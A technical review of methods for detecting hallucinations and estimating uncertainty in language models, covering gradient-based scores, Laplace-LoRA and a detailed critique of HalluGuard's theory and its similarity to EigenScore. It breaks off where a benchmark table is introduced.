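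For each score, the researchers trained a logistic regression to predict correctness and measured its AUROC over 300 bootstrap runs, which repeat the test on random resamples of the data. They compared the scores with three methods that sample additional answers. P(True) shows the model its own answer along with the alternatives and uses the probability it gives to the answer being true. Naïve entropy measures how much the sampled answers vary, and semantic entropy does the same after grouping answers with the same meaning. The table gives the average AUROC over the four models and the standard deviation:

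| Method | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.52 ± 0.07 | 0.55 ± 0.07 |
| Aleatoric score | 0.60 ± 0.04 | 0.60 ± 0.09 |
| Both combined | 0.61 ± 0.05 | 0.63 ± 0.08 |
| P(True) | 0.69 ± 0.06 | 0.55 ± 0.06 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 ± 0.03 | 0.54 ± 0.08 |
| Naïve entropy | 0.52 ± 0.04 | 0.51 ± 0.08 |

The gradient norm alone was close to chance on TriviaQA and only slightly better on TruthfulQA. The combined score had the highest AUROC on TruthfulQA, significantly above all three sampling methods, but most of that performance came from the aleatoric score. Adding the gradient norm raised the AUROC by 0.027 on TruthfulQA (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.054) and by 0.006 on TriviaQA, where the interval included zero.

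These averages conceal large differences between models:

| Model | TriviaQA, gradient norm | TruthfulQA, gradient norm | TruthfulQA, aleatoric | TruthfulQA, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| OLMo | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Phi-4 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

On TruthfulQA, adding the gradient norm helped with OLMo and Phi-4 but not with either Llama model. Phi-4 had both the best and worst results for the gradient norm. Since the logistic regression learns from labelled answers whether a high score indicates a right or wrong answer, an AUROC of 0.42 means that the relationship it learned tended to reverse on the test questions. Grünefeld and colleagues conclude that the scores cannot be relied on for individual answers because the results vary between models and runs.

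The direction of the relationship between gradient norm and correctness also changed from one model to another. When the researchers trained the classifier on the gradient norms of three models and tested it on the fourth, the average AUROC was 0.48 on TruthfulQA and 0.44 on TriviaQA. For Phi-4 it was 0.37 and 0.40. With one score as input, the AUROC on a new model depends only on whether the classifier learned the right direction, so it had learned the wrong one for Phi-4. Dividing each score by the squared length of the model's parameters did not help. Anyone who wants to use the score needs labelled answers from the same model, at least to find out whether high or low scores indicate wrong answers.

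The gradient norm took between 0.06 and 0.15 seconds per answer on one H100 processor, which was 46 to 107 times faster than the sampling methods. This speed is a reason to prefer it to sampling, but not to the aleatoric score, which is computed from the model's own token probabilities. The aleatoric score needs no backward pass and had a higher average AUROC on both benchmarks.

### Whether factual errors coincide with parameter disagreement

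Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that a model can get a fact wrong even when plausible parameter settings agree on the answer. On TriviaQA, a model may have memorised a distorted fact as firmly as a true one. On TruthfulQA, by contrast, there is a popular answer as well as the true one, and different parameter settings may favour different answers.

The theory allows for this, since the kernel posterior variance does not depend on whether the training labels are true. But the question-answering results do not establish it. The gradient norm relies on the equal-covariance assumption, which nobody has checked against a sampled posterior at this scale. The score also averages over whole answers, including words with no factual content. A near-chance result could mean that epistemic uncertainty is unrelated to factual errors, or that the gradient norm is a poor measure of it. The contrast between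 the benchmarks is also weak evidence, because the gradient norm alone reached only 0.55 on TruthfulQA, not significantly better than semantic entropy or P(True).

A more direct test is to improve the estimate of epistemic uncertainty and see whether error detection improves too. Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, provide the data for one. They estimate a large model's uncertainty from several small "draft" models, which some systems already run to propose tokens for the large model to check. If q₁ to q_K are the drafts' predicted distributions, q is their average and p is the large model's prediction averaged over plausible parameters, the estimate is

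average of KL(qₖ ‖ p) = average of KL(qₖ ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p)

The first term on the right is the disagreement among the drafts, and the second is the gap between their average and the large model. Both terms are zero if all the models give the same prediction, even if that prediction is wrong.

The large model was Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, and the drafts were versions of Llama 3.2 with three billion. To get reference values, Park and colleagues added random noise to the large model's weights and measured how much three noisy copies disagreed. Training each draft on a different part of the large model's output reduced the typical error of the estimate from 0.327 to 0.204 and raised its rank correlation with the reference from 0.88 to 0.92. They then used the scores to detect wrong answers on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems:

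| Source of the uncertainty score | AUROC for wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Noisy copies of the large model | 0.782 |
| Drafts without the extra training | 0.785 |
| Drafts with the extra training | 0.784 |

The better estimate of epistemic uncertainty did not detect errors any better, which fits Grünefeld and colleagues' explanation. However, the reference came from random noise rather than a real posterior, so the trained drafts may not have come closer to the true epistemic uncertainty.

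The AUROC of about 0.78 also limits how far the explanation can extend, because it shows that disagreement between models does track wrong answers on mathematics problems. A model can be unsure at many steps of a calculation, but it may misremember a title without being unsure at any point. Models that are individually unsure also tend to disagree, and the comparison does not include a score based on output confidence alone, so it does not show how much the disagreement adds.

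### Using the direction of the gradient

Gradient length discards nearly everything about a gradient, so a failure of length does not mean that gradients contain no information about errors. Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026), in *Grad Detect*, use direction instead, with a trained classifier. Their method has four steps:

1. Append a fixed reply, such as "Sure" or "Unfortunately", to the question, and compute the gradient of the model's loss on that reply. Keep only one weight matrix per layer.
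2. Average these gradients over labelled questions that the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly or declined to answer, to get reference gradients for each layer.
3. For a new question, compute the cosine similarity between its gradient and the reference gradients in every layer.
4. Feed the similarities to a small transformer that predicts which of the three groups the question belongs to.

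Each similarity is an average of tangent-kernel values between the new question and a group of labelled questions, apart from the division by gradient lengths. The kernel is computed from the parameter gradients of the loss on the fixed reply.

Kamat and colleagues tested eleven models with between one and twelve billion parameters. A language model compared each answer with the reference answer to label it correct or incorrect. The table gives the range of AUROCs on TriviaQA for separating the two:

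| Method | AUROC across eleven models |
|---|---|
| Grad Detect | 0.81 to 0.86 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.74 to 0.81 |
| Largest output probability | 0.73 to 0.79 |
| Classifier on the last layer's hidden states | 0.69 to 0.77 |

Results on TruthfulQA were almost the same, from 0.80 to 0.86. These figures are good evidence that parameter gradients carry information about correctness, but the method does not measure uncertainty. Every question is paired with the same fixed reply, so the gradient depends on the question and not on the model's answer. If the model answered the same question correctly once and incorrectly another time, both answers would get the same score. The classifier predicts which questions a particular model tends to get wrong, and it needs labelled examples to learn this.

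It is also unclear whether gradients were necessary. The hidden-state classifier used only the last layer, while Grad Detect used all of them. The classifier also did worse than plain output probability on every model, so it was a weak baseline. As with GradPCA, a fairer comparison would apply the same procedure to the activations of every layer.

Kamat and colleagues found that a classifier restricted to the last five layers keeps 98 to 99% of the full accuracy, and they state that these layers contain over 97% of the useful signal. But a classifier restricted to the first five layers keeps 96 to 97%, so the information is spread throughout the network. These percentages also look high because guessing would keep about two thirds of an accuracy of 76%.

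The AUROCs of Grad Detect and the gradient norm cannot be compared directly. Both studies used TriviaQA, but with different models and prompts, and Kamat and colleagues balanced the numbers of right and wrong answers. Semantic entropy, which both studies tested, averaged 0.55 in Grünefeld and colleagues' tests and scored at least 0.74 on every model in Kamat and colleagues' tests, so the set-up can change a method's AUROC by about 0.2.

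### Laplace approximations on adapters

The gradient norm does not use the training data, but a fine-tuned model's developers usually have the data for the last stage of training. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues used such data to apply the linearised Laplace approximation to large language models in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023). Their method, Laplace-LoRA, takes a model already fine-tuned with LoRA and considers uncertainty only in the added matrices, called the adapter, which had around six million parameters in their experiments.

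The method estimates the covariance C of the adapter's parameters from the fine-tuning data, using Kronecker-factored curvature. For a new question, the variance of an answer option's logit is gᵀCg, where g is the logit's gradient with respect to those parameters. This approximates the kernel posterior variance for the adapter's part of the tangent kernel. The method then samples logits from the resulting Gaussian, converts them to probabilities and averages them.

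If the fine-tuned model has a logit of 3 on two yes-or-no questions, it is 95% confident in "yes" for both. Averaging reduces this confidence to 93% for the first question if its logit has a variance of 1, and to 81% for the second if its logit has a variance of 9. Both answers remain "yes", but the model is less confident where the fine-tuning data leave the logit more uncertain.

Temperature scaling is a much simpler correction that divides all logits by a single number chosen on held-out data. Dividing by 2 reduces the confidence to 82% on both questions. With two options, temperature scaling can improve calibration but never changes the ranking of answers by confidence, so confidence's AUROC for detecting errors stays the same.

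#### What later comparisons found

Fine-tuning often makes a model overconfident. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur et al., 2026) compared Laplace-LoRA and its successors on text and image questions. On Winogrande, a two-option test of common sense, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 51% to 76%, but the negative log-likelihood also rose, from 1.66 to 2.61. This means the probabilities were worse overall, because the model gave very little probability to the correct option when it was wrong.

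Bayesian methods improved on ordinary fine-tuning mainly when the training set was small. As the Winogrande training set grew, all methods converged to similar results. On OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions common in earlier work, temperature scaling was competitive with two leading Bayesian methods at every model size. Samplawski and colleagues point out that fine-tuning adds little on several of the usual datasets. On ARC-Challenge, for example, it raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%.

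Laplace-LoRA performed inconsistently across datasets and needed far more memory than the other methods as models grew. It also did poorly when the researchers used uncertainty to choose which examples to label next. They suspect that the small training sets in that test gave a poor estimate of the curvature. Its calibration is still respectable. In tests on Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports an average calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) of 4.8 percentage points for Laplace-LoRA and 5.0 for its own method, though Laplace-LoRA was 1.8 points less accurate.

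Most of the successors no longer use the tangent kernel. BLoB, for example, learns a variance for each entry of one adapter matrix during fine-tuning. In *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024), Shi, Wang and colleagues instead add Gaussian noise to a finished adapter and search for the largest noise level that leaves its performance on a reference dataset almost unchanged. Both methods sample complete sets of adapter weights, usually ten, and run the whole model with each set, without linearising it.

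#### From multiple choice to free text

These results concern probabilities over a short list of options, one of which is correct. A free-text answer has no such list, so the model spreads probability over many phrasings of the same answer, and a false statement can consist of tokens that are each likely. The standard tests for adapters measure accuracy, calibration error and log-likelihood on multiple-choice questions, so success on them does not show that a method can find false sentences.

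The restriction to the adapter matters even more for factual errors, because a model learns most of its facts in pretraining and Laplace-LoRA treats the pretrained weights as known exactly. The adapter's covariance therefore omits any uncertainty about a fact, such as a date, that remains from pretraining. The variance can still be large for questions unlike the fine-tuning data, but it then measures only how unfamiliar they are relative to that data.

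One test by Samplawski and colleagues comes closer to error detection. They added heavy noise to medical images and measured the entropy of the model's predictions on the images it misclassified. Ordinary fine-tuning gave low entropy, meaning the model was confident in its mistakes, while Laplace and several other Bayesian methods gave much higher entropy. Temperature scaling was again competitive. But the test averaged entropy only over the errors, so it does not show whether entropy was lower on correctly classified images, as error detection requires.

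### Confident errors from spurious correlations

Some errors are hard to find because the model has learned a pattern that usually works. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studies errors from spurious correlations, which are statistical associations that do not determine the answer. For example, many people whose surnames end in "kov" were born in Russia, so a model may confidently give a Russian birthplace for someone with such a surname who was born elsewhere.

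The experiment used profiles of 20,000 fictional people, each with six attributes such as birth city, university and employer. With probability ρ, the surname determined the attribute, and otherwise it was random. Small models similar to GPT-2 were trained on descriptions of 10,000 of these people. To test the detectors, the models were asked for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training data and of new people whose names differed only in the middle name. Every answer about a new person counted as a hallucination.

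They tested five kinds of detector:

- Perplexity, which is high when the model finds its own text improbable.
- The entropy of the predicted token distribution.
- The same entropy within a sliding window of text.
- A score based on the log-determinants of similarity maps from the model's attention layers.
- A linear classifier trained on hidden states.

Some scores worked well when surnames carried no information, but their AUROCs fell sharply as ρ rose, and most were no longer useful at ρ = 0.9. The same happened when the researchers taught the profiles to SmolLM2, an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model. Training models to reply "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well at high ρ, and increasing model size from 100 million to one billion parameters did not help. The models also became worse at recalling facts about familiar people.

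The labelling rule affects how to interpret these failures. An invented person has no true birthplace, so the answers are unsupported rather than false. If the researchers had drawn new people from the same population at ρ = 0.9, guessing from the surname would have been right at least 90% of the time, and high confidence would have been well calibrated. The detectors failed to tell remembered answers from good guesses, which is a different task from telling right answers from wrong ones.

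In a second set of tests, which used real errors, Wang and colleagues gave SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, to GPT-5 and three open models. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it disagreed with the reference answer. They estimated the strength of an association by how often the subjects in the question and those in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. Asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, one model answered the Association for Computing Machinery instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The overlap with "computer scientist" was 0.079 for the wrong answer and 0.010 for the right one.

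The models reported more confidence and repeated the same answer more often when the overlap was higher. The five detectors were tested on two open models, where their performance declined steadily as overlap increased, and most were barely better than chance in the highest group. This evidence is observational, so questions with high overlap may also differ in other ways, such as difficulty.

#### The kernel theory

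Wang and colleagues use kernel regression to explain the failures. In their model, each input falls in either a correlation region, where 99% of the labels agree, or a noisy region, where the labels +1 and −1 are equally common. The detector flags an input when the absolute value of the prediction is below a threshold.

They consider kernel regression that fits every training label exactly but still predicts well on new inputs. They prove that, with enough data, its prediction at a new point is expected to be close to the average label there. That average is 0.98 or −0.98 in a correlation region (0.99 − 0.01, with either sign) and 0 in a noisy one, so any threshold below 0.98 misses new inputs in the correlation regions. Detection would be easy with a kernel so narrow that all inputs are unrelated under it, because the prediction would be 0 everywhere except at the training points, but the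 model would learn nothing that applies to new inputs.

The theorem covers very wide networks whose tangent kernel stays fixed, but it concerns the size of the prediction, not the kernel posterior variance. The two can behave very differently. Suppose each person's gradient is the sum of a part shared by everyone with the same surname and a part unique to that person. The parts are perpendicular, and each has a squared length of 1. A model trains on 99 people with one surname, all labelled +1:

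| Person | Prediction | Gradient-norm score | Noise-free posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| New, same surname | 0.99 | 2 | 1.01 |
| New, different surname | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Confidence barely distinguishes a familiar person from a new person with the same surname, and the gradient norm does not distinguish them at all. The posterior variance does distinguish them, whether or not the surname predicts anything. However, it would also be 0 for a familiar person whose training label was false.

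The example assumes that the kernel gives each individual as much weight as the surname. A network that learns to rely on surnames may shrink the individual part. If that part has a squared length of only 0.01 and the noise variance is 0.1, the posterior variance is 0.010 for a familiar person and 0.011 for a new one with the same surname. Ordinary variation between people could easily hide a difference this small. Wang and colleagues did not test a score based on parameter gradients, so their experiments do not show whether the posterior variance of a trained language model would separate the two groups.

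## How HalluGuard is derived and computed

In *HalluGuard*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026) use the tangent kernel to derive a detector meant to catch two kinds of hallucination at once. Data-driven hallucinations come from flawed, biased or incomplete knowledge acquired in training. Reasoning-driven hallucinations come from failures during generation, such as a logical misstep that later steps build on.

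In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a person saves $3 a day for four weeks, then buys a $12 toy, and should have $72 left. The model converts four weeks to 40 days, multiplies 3 by 40 and ends up with $108. By their account, the conversion error comes mainly from the data-driven part of the risk, and its growth into a wrong final answer comes from the reasoning-driven part. The mix of errors varies by task. They found reasoning errors in 98% of 1,985 wrong answers to mathematics problems and in 89% of 3,499 errors on a collection of instruction-following tasks.

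### The Hallucination Risk Bound

The theory represents each answer as a vector. An encoder converts the correct answer into u* and the model's answer into u. Because the model selects tokens at random, one question can produce many answers, and ū is the average of their vectors. By the triangle inequality,

‖u* − u‖ ≤ ‖u* − ū‖ + ‖u − ū‖

Zeng and colleagues call ‖u* − ū‖, the distance from the correct answer to the average answer, the data-driven term. The distance from the average answer to the actual one, ‖u − ū‖, is the reasoning-driven term. They then replace both distances with upper limits, which gives the Hallucination Risk Bound:

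‖u* − u‖ ≤ [1 + k₁ log O(P, L) + k₂ m/S] · inf ‖u* − v‖ + N exp(−Nε²/C) · α(e^(βT) − 1)

| Part of the bound | Intended meaning |
|---|---|
| inf ‖u* − v‖ | Distance from the correct answer to the nearest vector v that the model can reach |
| log O(P, L) | Complexity, which depends on the number of parameters P and the prompt length L |
| m/S | Mismatch between data distributions, divided by the strength of the task's signal in the kernel's leading eigenvectors |
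| N exp(−Nε²/C) | Effect of sampling N answers |
| e^(βT) − 1 | Growth of small deviations over T steps at rate β |

The remaining symbols are constants. The last factor grows with the number of steps, which makes long answers risky. With β = 0.05, it is 1.7 after 20 steps and 147 after 100.

The tangent kernel enters through the expression in square brackets, which is Zeng and colleagues' upper limit on the ratio Λ/γ. Here γ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix K that they call the NTK Gram matrix, and Λ is a matching upper constant. Céa's lemma, a result about approximate solutions of equations, limits the data-driven term to Λ/γ times the smallest achievable distance.

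### The three terms of the score

Nobody can evaluate the bound for a new answer, because u* is unknown. Zeng and colleagues also consider the step-by-step derivatives behind β too demanding to compute for models with billions of parameters. They therefore replace the bound with a score:

HalluGuard = det(K) + log σ_max − log κ²

The determinant det(K) stands for the data-driven part. Zeng and colleagues argue that a large determinant means the model's representations span enough independent directions to come close to the correct answer. In the slides for their conference talk, they say this term captures factual fidelity.

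The other two terms represent the reasoning-driven part. The decoder's input–output Jacobian at each step records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, and σ_max is the largest factor by which any step's Jacobian can stretch a small disturbance. Over T steps, a disturbance can grow by at most a factor of σ_max^T, so log σ_max replaces the growth rate β. Subtracting log κ², where κ is the condition number of K, is meant to penalise answers whose representations are unstable.

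To support this division, Zeng and colleagues report that the determinant correlates most strongly with a reading-comprehension benchmark and the other two terms with a mathematics benchmark.

### Problems with the data-driven term

The bound depends on which vectors count as reachable. Zeng and colleagues first define the reachable vectors as the encoder's output space, which contains the correct answer, u*. The distance from u* to the nearest reachable vector is then zero, so the data-driven term vanishes. Later they describe the reachable vectors as a smaller subspace, which avoids the problem, but the revised version of the paper still contains the original definition.

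There is a more serious problem even with the smaller subspace. Céa's lemma guarantees that an approximate solution is nearly as close to the true one as the subspace allows, but only if the approximation is a particular kind of projection of the true solution. Zeng and colleagues assume that the model's average answer ū is such a projection of u*. But a language model does not have the correct answer to project. If it repeats a popular misconception in every sample, ū is the vector of that misconception, even if the model could also produce the correct answer. The assumption therefore rules out one of the main errors that the score is supposed to detect.

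The expression in brackets also needs a strong assumption. In the appendix, Λ and γ are the upper and lower constants for the same matrix K, so Λ/γ is at least the condition number of K. Zeng and colleagues reach their limit by setting this ratio to about 1 for the infinite-width kernel. That would require the kernel's eigenvalues to be nearly equal, but the eigenvalues that Jacot and colleagues measured in a very wide network were not.

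#### The power of the determinant

The determinant comes from a separate upper bound on the distance inf ‖u* − v‖. In the main text, this bound is a constant times a negative power of det(K), so a larger determinant gives a smaller bound on the error. The appendix of the first version, from January 2026, derives the negative power from a result about the smallest eigenvalue. The proof needs an upper bound on that eigenvalue, but the result it uses is a lower bound, so the conclusion does not follow.

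The revised appendix replaces the faulty step. The smallest of r eigenvalues can't exceed their geometric mean, which is det(K) to the power 1/r. This gives

inf ‖u* − v‖ ≤ R det(K)^(s/r)

where R and s are positive constants. The power is now positive, so the limit rises with the determinant. The main text still has the negative power, and the formula for the score is unchanged.

Suppose K has two eigenvalues, with R = s = 1, and compare the corrected limit with one that has the opposite power:

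| Eigenvalues | Determinant | Limit with power ½ | Limit with power −½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 5 |

The corrected direction is reasonable given the proof's assumptions, one of which is that the correct answer has little weight along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. If all the eigenvalues in K are large, the eigenvectors left out of K may also have large eigenvalues, and the correct answer may have substantial weight along them.

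The corrected theorem no longer gives a reason to treat a large determinant as evidence of accuracy. It does not establish that the determinant has the wrong sign in the score, because a higher upper limit on the error does not prove that the error itself is higher.

### Problems with the reasoning-driven term

The sampling factor comes from a concentration inequality, which limits the probability that an average of N samples lies far from its expected value. Zeng and colleagues instead multiply the distance of a single answer by the inequality's exponential term. Suppose half of a model's possible answers have the vector 1 and half have −1. The average is 0, and every answer is at distance 1 from it however many the model generates. Yet N exp(−Nε²/C) approaches zero as N grows while the other constants stay fixed, so the bound falls below 1 for large N. The bound is also exactly zero when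 β = 0, although the sampled answers still differ.

The first version assumes that the vector of the generated text changes smoothly under small disturbances, but text changes in jumps, one token at a time. The revised appendix fixes this by applying the assumption to the average vector ū, which can vary smoothly because token probabilities do.

The condition number κ enters through a theorem that limits how far the model's output can move when its features change slightly. The limit on the variance grows with κ². This theorem again treats the output as a projection of the correct answer. Its proof also rewrites √λ_max/λ_min as κ/√λ_min, when it should be κ/√λ_max. With eigenvalues 4 and 1, the correct value is 2, but the proof's expression gives 4. The error makes the limit looser, but the limit still holds.

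Even in a valid bound of this form, the triangle inequality would separate errors by whether they are consistent across samples, not by their cause. A gap in knowledge or a mistake in reasoning can produce either kind of error. If the model in the savings example misreads "four weeks" in every sample, the average answer is the wrong one, and the entire error counts as data-driven. If a model has never learned a person's birth year and its guesses are spread evenly around the true year, the average can be correct, in which case the entire error counts as reasoning-driven.

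### Signs and scales

In a post introducing *HalluGuard*, Zeng writes that a higher score means a lower risk of hallucination. The theory in the main text does not fit this reading for all three terms:

| Quantity | Effect of an increase on risk, according to the main text | Effect of an increase on the score |
|---|---|---|
| det(K) | Lowers it | Raises it |
| σ_max | Raises it | Raises it |
| κ | Raises it | Lowers it |

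The log σ_max term raises the score when a model amplifies disturbances more, but the condition number term lowers it when the model is less stable. The first term therefore has the wrong sign if a high score means low risk, and the second has the wrong sign if a high score means high risk. Subtracting log σ_max would make the formula agree with the main text.

The scale of the determinant matters too. The determinant of a ten-by-ten matrix can be extremely large or small, so Zeng and colleagues use its logarithm in practice. They call the two versions equivalent because the logarithm preserves order. That is true of the determinant alone, but not of a sum. Take two matrices with the same σ_max, and leave that term out:

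| Eigenvalues | det(K) − log κ² | log det(K) − log κ² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 1 | 5.4 | −2.3 |
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 1.4 |

The first matrix has the higher score with the plain determinant and the lower score with the logarithm.

The appendix also recommends rescaling each term by its mean and spread on a validation set. It allows replacing σ_max with an average over steps and fitting separate weights for each task. Each choice can change how answers are ranked, so HalluGuard is a family of scores.

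### The procedure

For each question, Zeng and colleagues compute the matrix as follows:

1. Sample ten answers from the language model, at settings that favour its more probable tokens.
2. For each answer, take the hidden state at the final token in the middle layer.
3. Clip extreme activations. The thresholds are the top and bottom 0.2% of values in a stored set of 3,000 token embeddings.
4. Combine the ten vectors into what they call a task-specific NTK feature matrix, add a ridge of 0.001 to stabilise the calculation, and compute the singular values.

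A ridge is a small constant added to the diagonal of a matrix, which raises every eigenvalue by that constant. The singular values of a Gram matrix are its eigenvalues.

The only trained parts of the method are small projection layers. Zeng and colleagues say these layers align the eigenvalues of different language models without using hallucination labels. They report the optimiser and the range of learning rates but not the training objective. They chose the best setting on a held-out validation split but do not say how they judged it, so it is unclear whether labels influenced the choice.

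The ridge is intended for numerical stability, but it can determine much of the score when the model repeats itself. If two of the ten answers are identical, they have the same hidden state, and the smallest eigenvalue of their Gram matrix is zero. Adding the ridge raises it to 0.001 for every model and question, and the condition number becomes about 1,000 times the largest eigenvalue. In the version with log det(K), before any rescaling, the logarithm of the smallest eigenvalue has a weight of 3 in the total, with 1 from the determinant and 2 from κ².

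Zeng and colleagues do not explain how to obtain σ_max in their procedure. In the appendix, they suggest taking the largest Jacobian norm over the steps, but when motivating the score they call these Jacobians intractable for large models. They also report that, once the answers have been generated, clipping and computing the score from the Gram matrix takes less than a millisecond per question, which would be far too little time to calculate Jacobians for a model with billions of parameters.

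### The earlier EigenScore

The procedure closely resembles EigenScore, which Chen, Liu and colleagues introduced in *INSIDE* (2024). EigenScore also samples several answers to one question and represents each by a vector of hidden activations. It measures how much the vectors differ. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) gives its matrix as

Σ = ZᵀJZ

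The columns of Z are the N answer vectors, and J subtracts from each vector the mean of its own entries. The inner products between these centered vectors form an N × N matrix. The method adds a small ridge to this matrix and takes the logarithm of the determinant, which equals the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues.

EigenScore is low when the answers have nearly the same meaning, because their vectors then point in nearly the same direction and most eigenvalues are small. The score rises as the answers diverge and more eigenvalues become large. Chen and colleagues interpret the log-determinant as a differential entropy, a measure of how spread out a continuous distribution is. A high EigenScore therefore marks an answer as doubtful.

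Implementations differ. The one in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, averages the hidden states over all tokens of an answer and uses the last layer by default. It adds a ridge of 0.001, as HalluGuard does, and returns the mean logarithm of the singular values. A related method, LLM-Check, applies the same idea to the tokens of a single answer.

Consider two answers whose centred vectors have length 1. After adding a ridge of 0.001, the scores are as follows, with HalluGuard computed without its log σ_max term:

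| Answers | Inner product | Determinant | Condition number | EigenScore (mean log eigenvalue) | HalluGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same | 0.99 | 0.022 | 181 | −1.9 | −10.4 |
| Unrelated | 0 | 1.002 | 1 | 0.001 | 1.0 |

Both scores are higher for the unrelated answers. A high EigenScore is a warning, but under the reading in Zeng's post, a high HalluGuard score is a sign of safety. Under HalluGuard, a model that gives the same answer every time would then look riskier than one that gives unrelated answers, unless the projection layers or the log σ_max term reverse the order.

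The formula would be more coherent under the opposite reading, in which a high score means high risk. A large determinant and a low condition number would both indicate that the answers disagree, and a large σ_max would indicate that small disturbances grow, so all three terms would increase with risk. But this reading contradicts both Zeng's post and the argument that a large determinant means better representations and a high condition number means instability.

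Zeng and colleagues contrast the theory behind HalluGuard with INSIDE, which they describe as analysing static representations after the fact and giving a single measure of uncertainty. They say HalluGuard separates two sources of risk and models how errors compound. HalluGuard also adds the projection layers, the condition number and the amplification term to the computation. Apart from these additions, its log-determinant term is an EigenScore when the number of answers is fixed, up to a constant factor and details such as the layer and the centring.

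### Whether K is a tangent kernel

K, computed as Zeng and colleagues describe, is a Gram matrix of hidden states, not a tangent kernel. They define the tangent kernel correctly early in the paper, but their procedure for computing K never differentiates any output with respect to the language model's parameters.

Other details support this conclusion. The symbol Φ stands for the sentence encoder in the main text and for the "NTK feature matrix" in the appendix, where K = ΦᵀΦ. In one experiment, Zeng and colleagues replace the default encoder with separate text-embedding models such as BERT, whose vectors contain no parameter gradients of the language model under test. HalluGuard's calculation is also too fast to include gradients. It takes less than a millisecond, while gradients for ten answers would take at least 0.6 seconds at the speeds Grünefeld and colleagues measured. Zeng and colleagues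 have released code, and a gradient computation in that code would change this conclusion.

#### The case for the name

If a linear output v · h(x) were attached to the middle layer, its gradient with respect to v would be h(x), so the Gram matrix of that layer's hidden states would be exactly the output's tangent kernel with respect to v. This is the best defence of calling the matrix a tangent kernel, but the same argument applies to any Gram matrix, including the one in EigenScore. The kernel would also describe how the added output learns, not how the language model learned to answer.

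One could also claim that K approximates the middle layer's contribution to the language model's own tangent kernel. That contribution also depends on the derivatives backpropagated to the layer. If these derivatives were nearly the same for all ten answers, their inner products would be almost constant, and K's eigenvalues would be roughly proportional to the correct ones.

Zeng and colleagues do not test this, and it can fail badly. Suppose two answers have the same hidden state (1, 0), but their backward derivatives are (1, 0) and (0, 1):

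| Matrix | Entries | Condition number with a ridge of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Gram matrix of hidden states | All 1 | 2,001 |
| The layer's contribution to the tangent kernel | 1 on the diagonal, 0 elsewhere | 1 |

The hidden states make the answers look identical, while the gradients are perpendicular.

Zeng and colleagues also suggest a looser analogy with the tangent kernel. They describe K as a matrix built on small perturbations of the generation process and treat the ten sampled answers as such perturbations. The derivatives of the average answer with respect to those perturbations would have a Gram matrix similar in form to a tangent kernel. But the perturbations change the prompt, the logits or the hidden states, not the parameters. Ten separately sampled answers can also differ completely, so their hidden states need not approximate any derivative.

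Results about gradient descent, the kernel posterior variance and the linearised network all concern parameter gradients, so this distinction means they do not carry over to HalluGuard. The score could still be a good detector, as a measure of how much the sampled answers agree.

### Two checks of the theory

Zeng and colleagues tested the Hallucination Risk Bound in a synthetic study. They took a distribution of reasoning lengths from a dataset of questions on which early mistakes lead to further ones, and created artificial error curves by adding a little random noise to the bound's data-driven and reasoning-driven components. The bound stayed above these curves and had almost the same shape, which the researchers take as evidence that it correctly describes how errors grow.

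The curves come from the bound's components, so they would have had that shape even if errors in real language models grew completely differently. A real test would measure the distance between actual answers and correct ones at different lengths.

Zeng and colleagues also plot the two components against reasoning length. The data-driven component stays nearly constant or grows linearly, while the reasoning-driven one grows exponentially and is larger beyond a length of about 15. The reasoning-driven term is exponential in length by definition, so this plot is not independent evidence either.

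For the other check, Zeng and colleagues ran the smallest GPT-2 model (117 million parameters) on school-level mathematics problems for up to 18 generation steps. They measured the size of each step's actual Jacobian by automatic differentiation of the next-token logits and compared it with the proxy, log σ_max − log κ². They report that the two quantities rise and fall together almost perfectly, and that the proxy stays above the measured values.

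The result is hard to interpret because σ_max is by definition the largest of the measured Jacobian sizes. Unless σ_max was estimated in some other way, part of the agreement comes from comparing the Jacobians with themselves. The proxy is also not guaranteed to be an upper limit. Log σ_max is at least as large as the logarithm of every Jacobian size, but subtracting log κ² can put the proxy far below those logarithms. For example, with σ_max = 10 and κ = 100, log σ_max is 2.3 and the proxy is −6.9.

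This check did not measure whether the model's answers were wrong. It also differentiated the logits with respect to the model's inputs, so even perfect agreement would not connect the score to the tangent kernel.

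## What the hallucination benchmarks show

Zeng and colleagues compared HalluGuard with eleven other detectors on ten benchmarks, using nine language models from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Four benchmarks test question answering, three test multi-step reasoning, and three use open-ended or misleading prompts. They report that HalluGuard consistently did best, but the size of its lead depends on the rule for deciding which answers are wrong.

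### Two labelling rules

The first rule uses ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap between an answer and a reference answer. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both, doubles its length and divides by the combined length of the two texts. An answer usually counts as a hallucination if this score is below 0.3. The second rule uses another language model to judge whether the answer is correct.

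The table gives AUROCs on RAGTruth, which tests whether answers stay faithful to supplied documents. EigenScore, the earlier detector that HalluGuard closely resembles, was the best rival in every column:

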